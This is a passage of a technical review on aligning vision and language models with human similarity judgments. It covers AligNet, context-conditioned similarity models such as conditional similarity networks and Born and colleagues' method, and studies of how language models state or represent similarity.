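The clearest failure came when the researchers trained DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on the THINGS judgments, without a teacher model. They tried many settings, and in almost all of them the models became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. The models also agreed with people on THINGS less than the AligNet versions did, so they had most likely overfitted to the 1,854 photographs. The failure therefore probably has little to do with the respects in which people compare objects.

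Training with AligNet sometimes made models worse. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognizing objects in corrupted images and in drawings or sculptures, although the average over all the student models improved. For SigLIP2, a newer model, the effect on unusual images was negligible or negative. These tests still involved naming the kind of object, so it is again unlikely that the results were worse because the task depended on similarity in a different respect. SigLIP2 was already strong, and a teacher based on the older SigLIP may not have been able to improve it much.

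Textures look like a better candidate for a real conflict between respects, but the results are mixed. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested gLocal on a dataset of textures, few-shot accuracy fell by about one point for two of the four CLIP models and rose slightly for the other two. All four became better at detecting anomalous textures. People who compare everyday objects may pay little attention to texture, so the transformation could have weakened the models' representation of it, but a real conflict should have affected the models more consistently.

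In another test, models judged which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original, which depends on appearance instead of meaning. AligNet changed the scores very little. DINOv1 became significantly worse on one half of the test and better on the other, and most of the other students improved slightly. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because the researchers used only the first five layers of each network, and AligNet mainly changes later layers.

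The best evidence of a conflict comes from Levels. Before training the seven student models, the researchers fitted a linear transformation to THINGS for each one, as they had for the teacher. Agreement with people rose on broad triplets for all seven models but fell on fine triplets for five. For the smallest ImageNet classifier, it rose from 40.1 to 46.3 percent on broad triplets and fell from 51.3 to 43.4 percent on fine ones. So fitting these five models to one set of human judgments made them worse at predicting another, even though people picked the odd one out in both.

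With the full AligNet procedure, none of the students got worse on fine triplets, but not all comparisons within a category improved. On ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected, AligNet helped with animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS has too few objects related to those three groups.

### Levels of one hierarchy and respects that conflict

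AligNet could improve broad and fine comparisons together because fine categories fit inside broad ones. A model can place all dogs close together and still keep the terriers a little apart from the hounds. Comparisons in different respects can conflict. A red fire engine is more like a white ambulance in function and more like a tomato in color. A model with one fixed similarity per pair can put only one of them closer to the fire engine.

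Levels varies how broad the comparison is, but not the respect in which items are compared. The instructions let participants judge by meaning or appearance, but the dataset does not record which they used. A high score therefore shows that a model predicts people's default choices at several levels of detail.

Another experiment did tell people in what respect to compare images. Muttenthaler and colleagues picked 200 pairs of images for which AligNet and UnaligNet gave very different similarities, with both images in a pair from the same ImageNet category. For example, AligNet gave a much higher similarity than UnaligNet to two images of red pandas in different styles. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the images were in content and to ignore superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with UnaligNet's.

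This is strong evidence that AligNet captures similarity of content, but not that it captures human similarity in general. People asked about color or style might well have agreed more with UnaligNet. A second group could test this by judging only the visual features of the same 200 pairs. If UnaligNet matched their answers better than AligNet did, the pairs would have two well-defined sets of human answers, and neither would be the single correct one.

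The tasks on which AligNet helped most were also about kinds of things. The tests with changing kinds take their broad categories from a hierarchy of nouns, and people mostly sort random THINGS triplets by broad category. The gains are good evidence that this target is useful for such tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation and add that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

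Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory suggests how much a different respect could matter. In their communication game, Alice's answers teach Bob where a new object belongs. If the two disagree on a share ε of the questions, each answer gives him

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give each pair of agents a single ε, but Bob could agree with Alice more in one respect than in another. Suppose he disagrees with her on 10 percent of the questions when she compares things by kind and on 40 percent when she compares them by pattern. Each answer is then worth about 0.53 bits in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so Bob needs about 18 times as many answers to learn where a new fabric belongs by its pattern as he does to learn where a new animal belongs by its kind.

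## Models and datasets that record the context

A model that takes context as an input can place the red fire engine closer to the ambulance in one context and closer to the tomato in another, if its training data includes the context of the human judgments. Most similarity datasets leave out most of this context, but a few researchers have started to collect it or reconstruct it from older data.

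### Fixed points and adjustable weights

Most of these models build on Nosofsky's 1986 idea that things keep their positions in a mental space while attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. In one common form, the distance between x and y in context c is

d(x,y | c) = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …]

where the weights depend on c and add up to 1. Similarity falls as the distance grows.

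Suppose the first dimension is how animal-like a thing is and the second is how vehicle-like it is. A dog is at (1, 0), a horse-drawn cart at (1, 1) and a canoe at (0, 1). The table gives the distances for three sets of weights.

| Pair | Equal weights | Animal 0.8, vehicle 0.2 | Animal 0.2, vehicle 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cart | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cart and canoe | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
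| Dog and canoe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights on animals and vehicles, the cart is equally close to the dog and the canoe. More weight on animals pairs it with the dog, and more weight on vehicles pairs it with the canoe.

No weighting of the two dimensions makes the dog and the canoe the closest pair, because they differ on both dimensions and each of the other pairs differs on only one. If people were asked which things float and they grouped the dog with the canoe, leaving out the cart, the model would need a third dimension. The theory is testable because it rules out some judgments, unlike a list with a separate similarity for every pair in every context, which could fit any judgment.

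In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky worked out the positions of 16 stimuli from the mistakes people made when identifying them. He then used these positions to predict how people would categorize the stimuli in four other tasks. The predictions were accurate, but only when he assumed that attention changed the similarities from task to task.

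Sixteen stimuli form 120 pairs, so separate tables for four tasks would contain 480 similarities. If the stimuli vary on two dimensions, 32 coordinates and one free weight per task can replace those 480 values. This reduction is good evidence that context effects can be orderly. But the stimuli were simple, with dimensions that people can attend to separately. An engineer starts with photographs, embeddings whose dimensions have no obvious meaning, and contexts that nobody has tested.

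### A mask for each respect

If each similarity judgment is labeled with the respect in which the items were compared, a network can learn the dimensions and the weights together. Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016) did this in *Conditional Similarity Networks* with 50,000 photographs of shoes. Each shoe had labels for its type, heel height, method of closing and the group the shop sold it for (women, men, girls or boys). For each of these four respects, the researchers made 200,000 training triplets, such as two shoes with similar heel heights and one with a different heel height.

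The network gives each shoe 64 coordinates. It also learns one mask per respect, a list of 64 nonnegative numbers that multiply the coordinates before the network measures the distance. A mask value of 0 removes a dimension, and a value of 2 has the same effect as a weight of 4 in Nosofsky's formula. The training loss for a triplet is

max{0, D(similar pair) − D(different pair) + h}

where D is the distance under the mask for that respect and h is a small margin. The loss is zero once the similar shoes are closer together than the different ones by at least h.

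The researchers tested the networks on new triplets. They also checked whether training had removed useful information from the networks' features by testing how well a new classifier could use those features to recognize 30 brands.

| Network | Errors on new triplets | Brands recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on triplets | – | 54.0% |
| One space for all four respects | 23.7% | 49.1% |
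| A separate network for each respect | 11.4% | – |
| One network with learned masks | 10.7% | 53.7% |

Guessing would give a 50 percent error rate, so the single space still learned a good deal. But it made more than twice as many errors as the network with masks, and it became worse at recognizing brands. Veit and colleagues think the contradictory triplets pushed the whole network in inconsistent directions.

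The THINGS judgments also mix respects, yet AligNet, which learned indirectly from them, mostly improved vision models. The results likely differ because the shoe triplets came from product labels, in equal numbers for four largely unrelated respects. People given no instructions probably agree much more about which respects matter. The shoe results therefore show what happens when respects conflict, but give little idea of how often they do in human data.

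Masks also require someone to list the respects in advance. *Learning Similarity Conditions Without Explicit Supervision* (2019) removes part of that requirement, because nobody has to label the triplets by respect. Its network learns several masks, a separate branch computes a weight for each, and the final embedding is the weighted sum of the masked embeddings.

A newer approach uses ordinary language to specify the respect in which images are compared. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a large dataset in which people judged the same triplets of images in several respects, each described in free text. It also introduces a similarity measure that takes a text prompt along with two images. Two photographs of cars, for example, come out as fairly similar in color and camera distance but quite different in roof style and in the direction the cars face.

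This dataset is close to what a context-conditioned target requires, because it records several answers to the same triplet and the question behind each answer. The remaining difficulty is getting a model to judge each aspect of similarity separately. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* lists concept entanglement as a limitation, meaning that a prompt about one aspect can also bring in another. For example, if most red cars in a collection are sports cars, a score for color may partly reflect body shape.

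### Eight photographs around a ninth

Context can also be another picture. The largest dataset of this kind comes from *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020). Online workers saw a grid of nine photographs and picked the one most similar to the photograph in the center, then the second most similar. When the center photograph showed beer bottles, one worker picked a plastic water bottle first and a moka pot second. The dataset covers 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 384,277 grids judged by 5,572 people.

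Roads and Love collected judgments in rounds. After each round, they fitted an embedding to all the judgments so far and used it to choose the grids likely to be most informative. They avoided random selection, which the THINGS researchers used for their triplets, because a random grid might contain a fire truck, a banana, a squid and a tiara, and people's choices among such things tend to be arbitrary.

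In about three quarters of the new grids, all eight options came from the 500 photographs closest to the center photograph in the current embedding. The other quarter had two options from that neighborhood and six from elsewhere. These mixed grids could reveal that a photograph was misplaced, since people would then ignore its supposed neighbors.

The dataset therefore contains many more fine-grained comparisons than THINGS. It is also less neutral, because the options depend on an embedding, which depends on earlier answers. An average over these grids mostly describes how people choose among fairly similar things.

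Roads and Love used the data to fit an ordinary context-free embedding. Each grid gives 13 comparisons, since the first choice beats seven other options and the second choice beats six. Their embedding got 80.7 percent of these comparisons right on the data used to fit it. The best of the 12 image networks they tested got 75.2 percent without training on the judgments. Roads and Love did not expect a perfect score from any model, because people may disagree with one another and may not always make the same choices themselves.

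### A similarity computed from the context image

Six years later, Frieda Born, Tom Neuhäuser and colleagues reused these judgments in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They treated the center photograph as the context and turned each grid into as many as six triplets, each containing the two photographs the worker had picked and one of the six the worker had not. The model has to identify the odd one out given the context, and the right answer is always the unpicked photograph. Removing triplets with two images from the same ImageNet category left 1,003,759 for training and about 125,000 each for validation and testing.

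The method starts with the embeddings of an existing vision model, which has 768 numbers per image and does not change during training. A linear transformation adjusts each embedding and then scales it to length 1. The similarity of images i and j in context c is

s(i,j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted embeddings and A_c is a table of 768 by 768 weights computed from the context image. In the toy example, A_c would have 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cart, scaled to length 1, is at (0.71, 0.71), so its similarity is 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 to the dog and 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14 to the canoe.

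The off-diagonal entries let the model weight combinations of dimensions as well as single ones. Born and colleagues note that this makes the model more flexible than people, whose attention seems restricted to certain dimensions.

A full table for every context would be too much to learn, so the model computes a smaller one, B_c, with 16 or 32 rows of 768 numbers. It then sets

A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

This also guarantees that no image has a negative similarity to itself. A single linear layer turns the embedding of the context image into B_c. When B_c has 32 rows, this layer has almost 19 million weights.

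The usual softmax converts the three pairwise similarities into choice probabilities, and training minimizes

−(1/n) Σ ln p + λ₁‖W − I‖² + (λ₂/n) Σ ‖A_c − I‖²

The first term is the usual alignment loss, and the second limits changes to the embeddings much as the penalty in gLocal does. The third is new and keeps the similarity in each context close to the ordinary cosine.

The third term can do this only loosely. B_c has 32 rows, so in any one context the model can compare images along at most 32 directions and ignores at least 736 others. The term therefore can't fall below 736λ₂. It is smallest when the model treats the 32 directions equally, but those directions can change with the context.

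The researchers applied the method to three vision models and to versions of those models already trained with AligNet. For comparison, they also trained the linear transformation without the context. The table gives the percentage of test triplets each model got right.

| Vision model | Unadapted | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
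| DINOv2, after AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, after AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT, original | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, after AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Using the context image added between 6.7 and 10 points, although the paper's statistical appendix gives the gain for the original DINOv2 as 8.1 points instead of 6.7. The extra parameters alone could not have produced this improvement. In any single context the model has one fixed table of weights, so without information from the context image it would do little more than apply another linear transformation.

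The AligNet rows are the most informative. Further training without the context added at most 2.4 points to those models, while adding the context gave about nine more. A better context-free embedding would probably not have closed that gap. Once both had the context, the original SigLIP did nearly as well as the AligNet version, but the original ViT stayed far behind.

In one test case, which resembles the toy example, the triplet was a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, and the context was a deer. Without the context, the model paired the two vehicles and left out the dog. With the deer as context, it left out the canoe, in line with the worker's choices.

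### How the context image gives the answer away

The workers picked the two photographs most like the one in the center, rather than an odd one out. The researchers inferred that those two were also more like each other than like the rest. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the original task did not require this. Someone might match beer bottles with a water bottle and a moka pot because they all hold drinks, but still find the moka pot more like a kettle elsewhere in the grid than like the water bottle.

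The right answer in every triplet is the photograph that the worker found least like the context image. A model could therefore find it by comparing each photograph with the context image, without comparing the three photographs with one another.

The method of Born and colleagues can use this. If one row of B_c is a copy of the context embedding, the similarity of i and j increases by the product of their similarities to the context. The pair that most resembles the context then gets the largest increase. For example, the dog's fixed similarity to the deer might be 0.7, the cart's 0.5 and the canoe's 0.1.

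| Pair | Fixed similarity | Bonus from the deer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cart | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Cart and canoe | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Dog and canoe | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The odd one out changes from the dog to the canoe, although every similarity in the calculation stays the same. The rule would still be sensible, and it resembles the one Yearsley and colleagues proposed for choices between spirals. But the change wouldn't show that the deer affected how similar people find the dog and the cart.

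Roads and Love's results suggest how well the shortcut of leaving out the photograph least like the context might work. If a network ranks a picked photograph above an unpicked one 75 percent of the time, it ranks both picked photographs above the unpicked one between 50 and 75 percent of the time, depending on how much its errors overlap. So an image classifier with no training on human judgments could score in that range by using the shortcut. The best context-sensitive model scored 68.7 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 75 percent includes comparisons between first and second choices, and Born and colleagues excluded some triplets. But the scores are close enough that the shortcut should be the baseline for context-sensitive models.

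The test set may also have been fairly easy. The researchers kept all the triplets from one grid together, so the test grids were new. But every worker contributed to both training and testing, and each photograph appears in about 69 grids on average, so most photographs in the test grids had probably appeared in training too. The results don't show how well the method would work for new people or new collections of images.

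It is also unclear how much models can still improve, because only one worker judged each grid. To estimate a noise ceiling, Born and colleagues treated triplets as repeats if their images came from the same ImageNet categories, and averaged the share of the most common answer. This can overestimate the ceiling when there are few repeats. For example, if all three answers are equally likely, no model can be right more than a third of the time. But with two repeats, the answers agree a third of the time, which counts as 100 percent, and differ the rest of the time, which counts as 50 percent, so the estimate would average 67 percent. Treating different photographs of a category as the same image has the opposite effect, because some of the disagreement comes from differences between the photographs.

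To build a better dataset, researchers could show several people the same three photographs with different context images and ask them directly for the odd one out. They could then pick the triplets where the majority answer changed with the context and count how often the model's answer changed too. The comparison could include a model that uses only each photograph's similarity to the context.

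Born and colleagues leave goals, recent experience and the direction of a comparison to future work. Their model cannot represent direction, because A_c is symmetric. Goals are harder to add, because a photograph rarely shows them. The model does show that training toward a context-conditioned target is practical when the model can already embed the context.

### Changing the context on purpose

Two related projects at New Mexico State University, presented at a vision science conference in May 2026, deliberately vary the context instead of reconstructing it afterward. In the first, *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues, 2026), people rated the similarity of medical pathology images and of household items under different conditions designed to shift their judgments. The researchers then trained vision models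 on the ratings from each condition.

The models' performance differed widely between conditions, as one would expect if the context of data collection affects what a model learns. The conference abstract gives no figures and does not identify the best conditions. A model could also do worse because one condition produced noisier ratings, or because people in it compared items in a respect that was of little use for the test. Daggett and colleagues caution that performance alone may not be a good measure of representational alignment. For example, a model could classify pathology slides well using features that no pathologist looks at.

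Researchers would need to test every model on judgments from every condition to separate these explanations. If each model did best on its own condition, then the conditions produced different but learnable similarities. If the model from one condition did best everywhere, then the judgments from the other conditions were probably just noisier.

The second project, *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues, 2026), is a database of judgments about histology images, which are photographs of tissue under a microscope. The judgments come from the odd-one-out task, run in three conditions. In the narrow condition, all three images show the same pathology. In the intermediate one, they show the same type of tissue with mixed pathologies, and in the broad one, both the tissues and the pathologies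 differ.

Medical images are a good choice because the right context depends on the task. A system that sorts slides by organ needs only broad distinctions, but one that helps a pathologist grade a tumor must detect differences that people would hardly notice if they were also comparing slides from another organ. Averaging similarity judgments across both kinds of comparison could serve neither system very well.

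The abstract reports that the conditions shift perceived similarity, but not by how much. The conditions also differ in which images appear together. If people see a pair of slides with the same pathology only in the narrow condition, nobody can tell whether that pair's perceived similarity would have changed in a broader one. Any pairs that appear in more than one condition would therefore be the most useful part of the database. Del Sordo and colleagues also recorded answers and written reasons from three AI systems for the same triplets, so the database could show whether a change of context affects people and AI systems alike.

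### Removing the context instead

Some researchers treat the effects of context as errors to correct before training a model. One such effect is that a person's rating depends on what they have just seen or answered. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and Wilder (2010) asked people to estimate lengths and used the sequence of trials to correct the estimates, which reduced the error by more than 20 percent. Michael Mozer also worked on the 2026 study by Born and colleagues, which cites an unsupervised method by Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011) that learns the correction without needing the true answers.

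A simplified version shows how such a correction can work. Suppose each rating moves a fifth of the way from the person's real opinion toward the previous rating:

rating = 0.8 × opinion + 0.2 × previous rating

Someone whose opinion of the similarity between horse and cow is 7 will answer 6.0 if the previous rating was 2, and 7.4 if it was 9. Solving for the opinion gives (6.0 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 7 in the first case and (7.4 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 7 in the second. The correction recovers the same value in both cases because the example assumes the person has one fixed opinion.

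Length estimates meet that assumption, and the researchers could check their corrections against the true lengths. Similarity ratings have no true values to check against. A correction that gave sunrise and sunset the same rating with and without sunbeam in view would make the data more consistent, but it would also remove the evidence that people rate the pair differently in the two contexts.

Whether a shift in similarity ratings is noise depends on what the model is for. If people rate two photographs as more similar because they gave the previous pair a high rating, nobody would want an image search to reproduce that. It makes sense to remove the effect, or to show the pairs in random order and average the ratings, since no order is more correct than another. But if two pathology slides look less alike because a third shows the same disease, the shift is useful information, because a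 pathologist choosing between close diagnoses needs that sensitivity. The dataset should then record what caused the shift.

A practical rule is to keep a context effect if the same context will occur when people use the model and they would want its answer to change accordingly. The same effect can therefore be useful in one product and noise in another. For example, a shop's image search should probably respond to whether a customer is matching colors or looking for the same type of shoe, but a system that removes duplicate photographs should ignore both goals.

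The difficult cases are those in which one event both adds noise to a rating and changes the respect in which a person compares two things. Suppose a person rates ten pairs of pets and then compares a snake with a raccoon. The earlier ratings may pull the new number up or down, which is noise for most purposes. The pets may also have made the person think about keeping the two animals at home, which changes the respect. An unsupervised correction that only tries to make ratings more consistent could remove both effects.

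The two effects should change ratings in different ways, though. A pull toward the last number should affect whatever pair comes next, including a snake and a garden hose. A change in the respect in which the judge compares things should raise the rating for the snake and the raccoon much more than the rating for the snake and the hose. Researchers can separate the two effects only if the dataset keeps the order of the trials and the identity of each judge. These details are easy to record but can't be recovered from averaged ratings.

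## Language models that can be told the respect

Because a language model takes text as input, a prompt can state the respect and direction of a comparison, as well as the judge's goal, which a photograph rarely shows. The same model can compare a horse with a bicycle as things to ride, as things that need feeding, or with no respect named, and nobody has to fit new weights for each comparison.

A language model's embedding of a word also changes with context. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that every layer updates using the text before it. "Horse" therefore gets different numbers after "ways to reach the next village" than after "animals with hooves". Researchers who want a single embedding for "horse" have to choose a text to put it in, or average over several.

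Some researchers already train language models to judge similarity in a stated respect. In *PoLi-RL* (2025), a training method for this task, the model gets two sentences and a condition, and rates their similarity from 1 to 5 on that condition alone. "A man rides a brown horse" and "a woman rides a brown pony" might get a 5 for the color of the animal and a 1 for the sex of the rider. A condition such as "the animal" can still be too vague, because two sentences about dogs match in the type of animal but could differ in what the dogs are doing. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) replaces ambiguous conditions like this with clearer ones such as "type of animal".

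### Stated and internal similarity

A language model has two kinds of similarity. Its stated similarities are its answers to questions about how alike things are. Its internal similarities are computed from its activations, usually as the cosine between the embeddings of two words. "Alignment" can refer to either, and a model can match people on one but not the other.

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) measured both in 32 small and mid-sized models. People had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and the researchers counted how often each model agreed with the majority across 2,539 triplets. The table shows results for some of the models trained to follow instructions. Guessing would score 50 percent.

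| Model | Internal similarity | Stated similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma2-2B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |
| One person | – | 82% |

The internal figures come from each model's best layer, which biases them slightly upward. Even so, the smallest models evidently contain information about similarity that they do not use when answering.

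The question specified no respect other than closeness in meaning. Most people matched "cat" with "meow" rather than "rat", while the internal similarities of every model without instruction training favored "rat". Both answers are reasonable, since cats and rats are both animals and a meow is a sound cats make. The models may just have defaulted to a different respect than people did.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' answers with the models' own activations rather than with human judgments. In one task, the model saw a noun and picked the two most related words out of 16. In another, it named five words that came to mind. The researchers used each set of answers to calculate similarities among 5,000 nouns. On average, these correlated with the similarities in the model's activations at 0.43 for the first task and 0.18 for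 the second. The activation similarities of the other seven models predicted a model's activation similarities much better (0.74) than its own answers did.

The text around a word also affected the correlation. For the first task, it was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they placed the word in the task's instructions. Internal similarity therefore depends on context, and a paper that reports it has to specify the prompt and the layer. Stated similarities depend on context too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that they varied more from task to task in the early models it tested than in people.

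Internal similarity can also follow the wrong feature. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), models' internal similarities depended more on sentence structure than on who did what to whom, while people's similarity judgments depended more on who did what to whom. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same structure but describe different events.

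Asymmetries are easier to find in the similarity judgments a model states than in its activations when these are compared by cosine, which gives the same value in both directions. To avoid this limit, *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) trains a classifier to recognize words from their embeddings and uses its mistakes as the measure of similarity. The classifier may mistake "leopard" for "tiger" more often than the reverse.

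### Which models answer most like people

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, and it uses stated similarity, although its title refers to representations. It tested 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. The prompt asked which of two items was most similar to a third but did not specify in what respect. Each model answered 35,000 questions, and the researchers fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to its answers.

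They then rotated, rescaled and shifted each model's embedding to fit the human THINGS embedding as closely as possible. They scored each model by the share of variance in the human embedding that its fitted embedding explained. The table shows how properties of the models related to this score, first separately and then together in one regression.

| Property of the model | Separately | Coefficient with the others included |
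|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | Higher score | 0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Length of the embeddings | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Longest text it can process | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Also trained on images | No effect | −0.10 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | Not significant |

Instruction training was the strongest predictor, and remained so when the researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words. This could be partly because models without instruction training answer questions badly, whatever their activations contain. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Linhardt and colleagues found that instruction training also raised the agreement between models' activations and people's judgments, from 66 to 79 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. All of this evidence is correlational, as Studdiford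 and colleagues acknowledge.

General ability was not enough for a high score. The score correlated at 0.74 with one benchmark of hard and varied tasks, but only 0.36 with one of multistep reasoning. Some open models scored higher than GPT-5.4 despite much weaker benchmark results. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, also did notably well.

The fastText result is less surprising given that the human embedding averages over whatever respects the THINGS workers had in mind, which suits a method with one fixed embedding per word. A test without a stated respect can't reward a model for adapting to one, but it does measure the respects people use by default. These defaults seem to apply more widely than one might expect. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports that people agree on which of three randomly chosen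 words are most related, and that GPT-4 predicts their choices very well.

### Similar in size or in kind

A second study from the same group, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), did specify the respect in which objects were to be compared. It used 46 round objects, 25 artifacts and 21 fruits and vegetables, and the two groups had similar ranges of size. People had judged which of two objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. Three models answered 2,500 questions under each of three prompts. One prompt asked about size, one about kind, and a neutral one asked only which object was most similar.

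The researchers again fitted embeddings to the stated choices, this time with two dimensions. The table gives the correlations between the models' embeddings and those from people.

| Model | Neutral prompt, human kind | Kind prompt, human kind | Neutral prompt, human size | Size prompt, human size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
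| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

By default, the models compared objects mostly by kind. The size prompt made them much better at picking the object closer in diameter, but it brought only one of the three models closer to people's size judgments, and it moved Qwen further away. With only 46 objects, some of these differences could be noise.

One possible reason is that people asked about size don't entirely ignore kind. The neutral prompt produced answers based on kind, yet its embeddings still correlated with human size judgments at 0.50 or more. If so, a model that followed the instruction more strictly than people do would match them less well. Comparing the size judgments of two separate groups of people would show how high a correlation to expect.

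The researchers also tried to impose a respect by keeping the neutral prompt and changing the models' activations, which resembles setting attention weights by hand. This worked no better than naming the respect in the prompt. On the smaller Gemma model, the best method reached 0.59 for kind, compared with 0.76 for prompting, and 0.56 for size, about the same as prompting.

### Countries in both orders

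Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in which Tversky and Gati had students rate 21 pairs of countries in both orders. They asked eight models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama, for ratings from 0 to 20. They varied the wording of the question ("assess the degree to which" A is similar to B, "is A similar to B", and "how similar are A and B") and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for 96 combinations in all.

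A combination had to pass two tests to count as human-like. The model had to rate the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse, by a statistically significant margin. Its ratings for the two orders also could not differ significantly when both appeared in one prompt. The researchers assumed that people would be consistent in that case, but had no human data on it.

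The text counts nine combinations that passed, while the table lists eight. Either count is weak evidence for an order effect, because about five of the 96 combinations would pass the first test by chance if order had no effect. In the eight listed combinations, the *t* statistics ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, compared with 2.92 for the students. Three of the eight used the wording "how similar are A and B", for which Tversky expected no asymmetry. GPT-4 passed only with the wording closest to the original, and only at one of four temperatures.

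These models therefore mostly failed to show the human asymmetry, which was itself small. Uprety and colleagues point out that a shop may prefer a model without the asymmetry. Two customers asking how similar the same two phones are should probably get the same answer, whichever phone they name first.

### Numbers as quantities or as strings of digits

The number 785 is more like 791 as a quantity, but more like 685 as a string of digits, because only one digit differs. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, used this ambiguity to test six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

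Each model rated the similarity of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain prompt just gave the two numbers. In the others, each number appeared inside int() or str(), programming notation for a whole number and a string of characters. The researchers then tried to explain the ratings with two distances. Edit distance is the number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance comes from research on how people represent quantities, and apart from a tiny correction for zero it is

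d(x,y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. It is 0.008 for 785 and 791, and 0.127 for 785 and 685. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
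| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Both prompts moved the ratings in the expected direction, but neither removed the influence of the other respect. Numerical distance still explained more than edit distance under str(), perhaps partly because the prompt still called the items "numbers". The researchers collected no human ratings, so the experiment can't show whether people would shift as much.

They also trained linear predictors on the activations of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions of numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with the actual distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap is inevitable because numbers that share digits are often close in size. Still, the activations contained information about both kinds of similarity.

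The mixture can lead to mistakes even when the goal is obvious. Another prompt called for a compound at 785 parts per million and asked the model to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Across many such problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37 percent of the time with three-digit numbers and 47 percent with five-digit ones. GPT-4o was wrong in 0.02 and 0.41 percent of cases, so stating the purpose was almost enough for the better model.

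### A human process or the pattern of human answers

If a model's answers shift as people's do, it may be comparing things as people do, or it may have learned which answers people tend to give. Tversky's country experiments are famous, so the training data probably includes descriptions of them. A model could also learn an asymmetry from text in which people liken one country to another more often than the reverse.

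Evidence from consumer choice suggests that a cue can change a model's choices much as it changes people's without changing the model's sensitivity to features as expected. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports 140,000 trials in which models chose between products after cues that lead people to focus on quality or on price. The cues changed every model's choices, broadly as they do people's, but only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the predicted change in sensitivity to the products' features.

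For example, suppose *q* is how much better an expensive coffee maker is than a cheap one, and that without a cue a model chooses the expensive one with probability 1 / (1 + e^−q). A cue that emphasizes quality could double the weight of *q*, or it could add 1 to *q* every time, which amounts to a fixed preference for the expensive product.

| *q* | No cue | Double weight on quality | Fixed preference |
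|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 50% |

Testing only products with *q* = 1 would not distinguish the two. Similarly, a model asked about size might give size more weight, or it might just avoid objects of the same kind. Triplets in which the object closest in size is also the same kind would show which it does. The findings on products are partly consistent with a shared process, though, because the same paper concludes that models first categorize the problem, as a theory of human choice proposes that people do.

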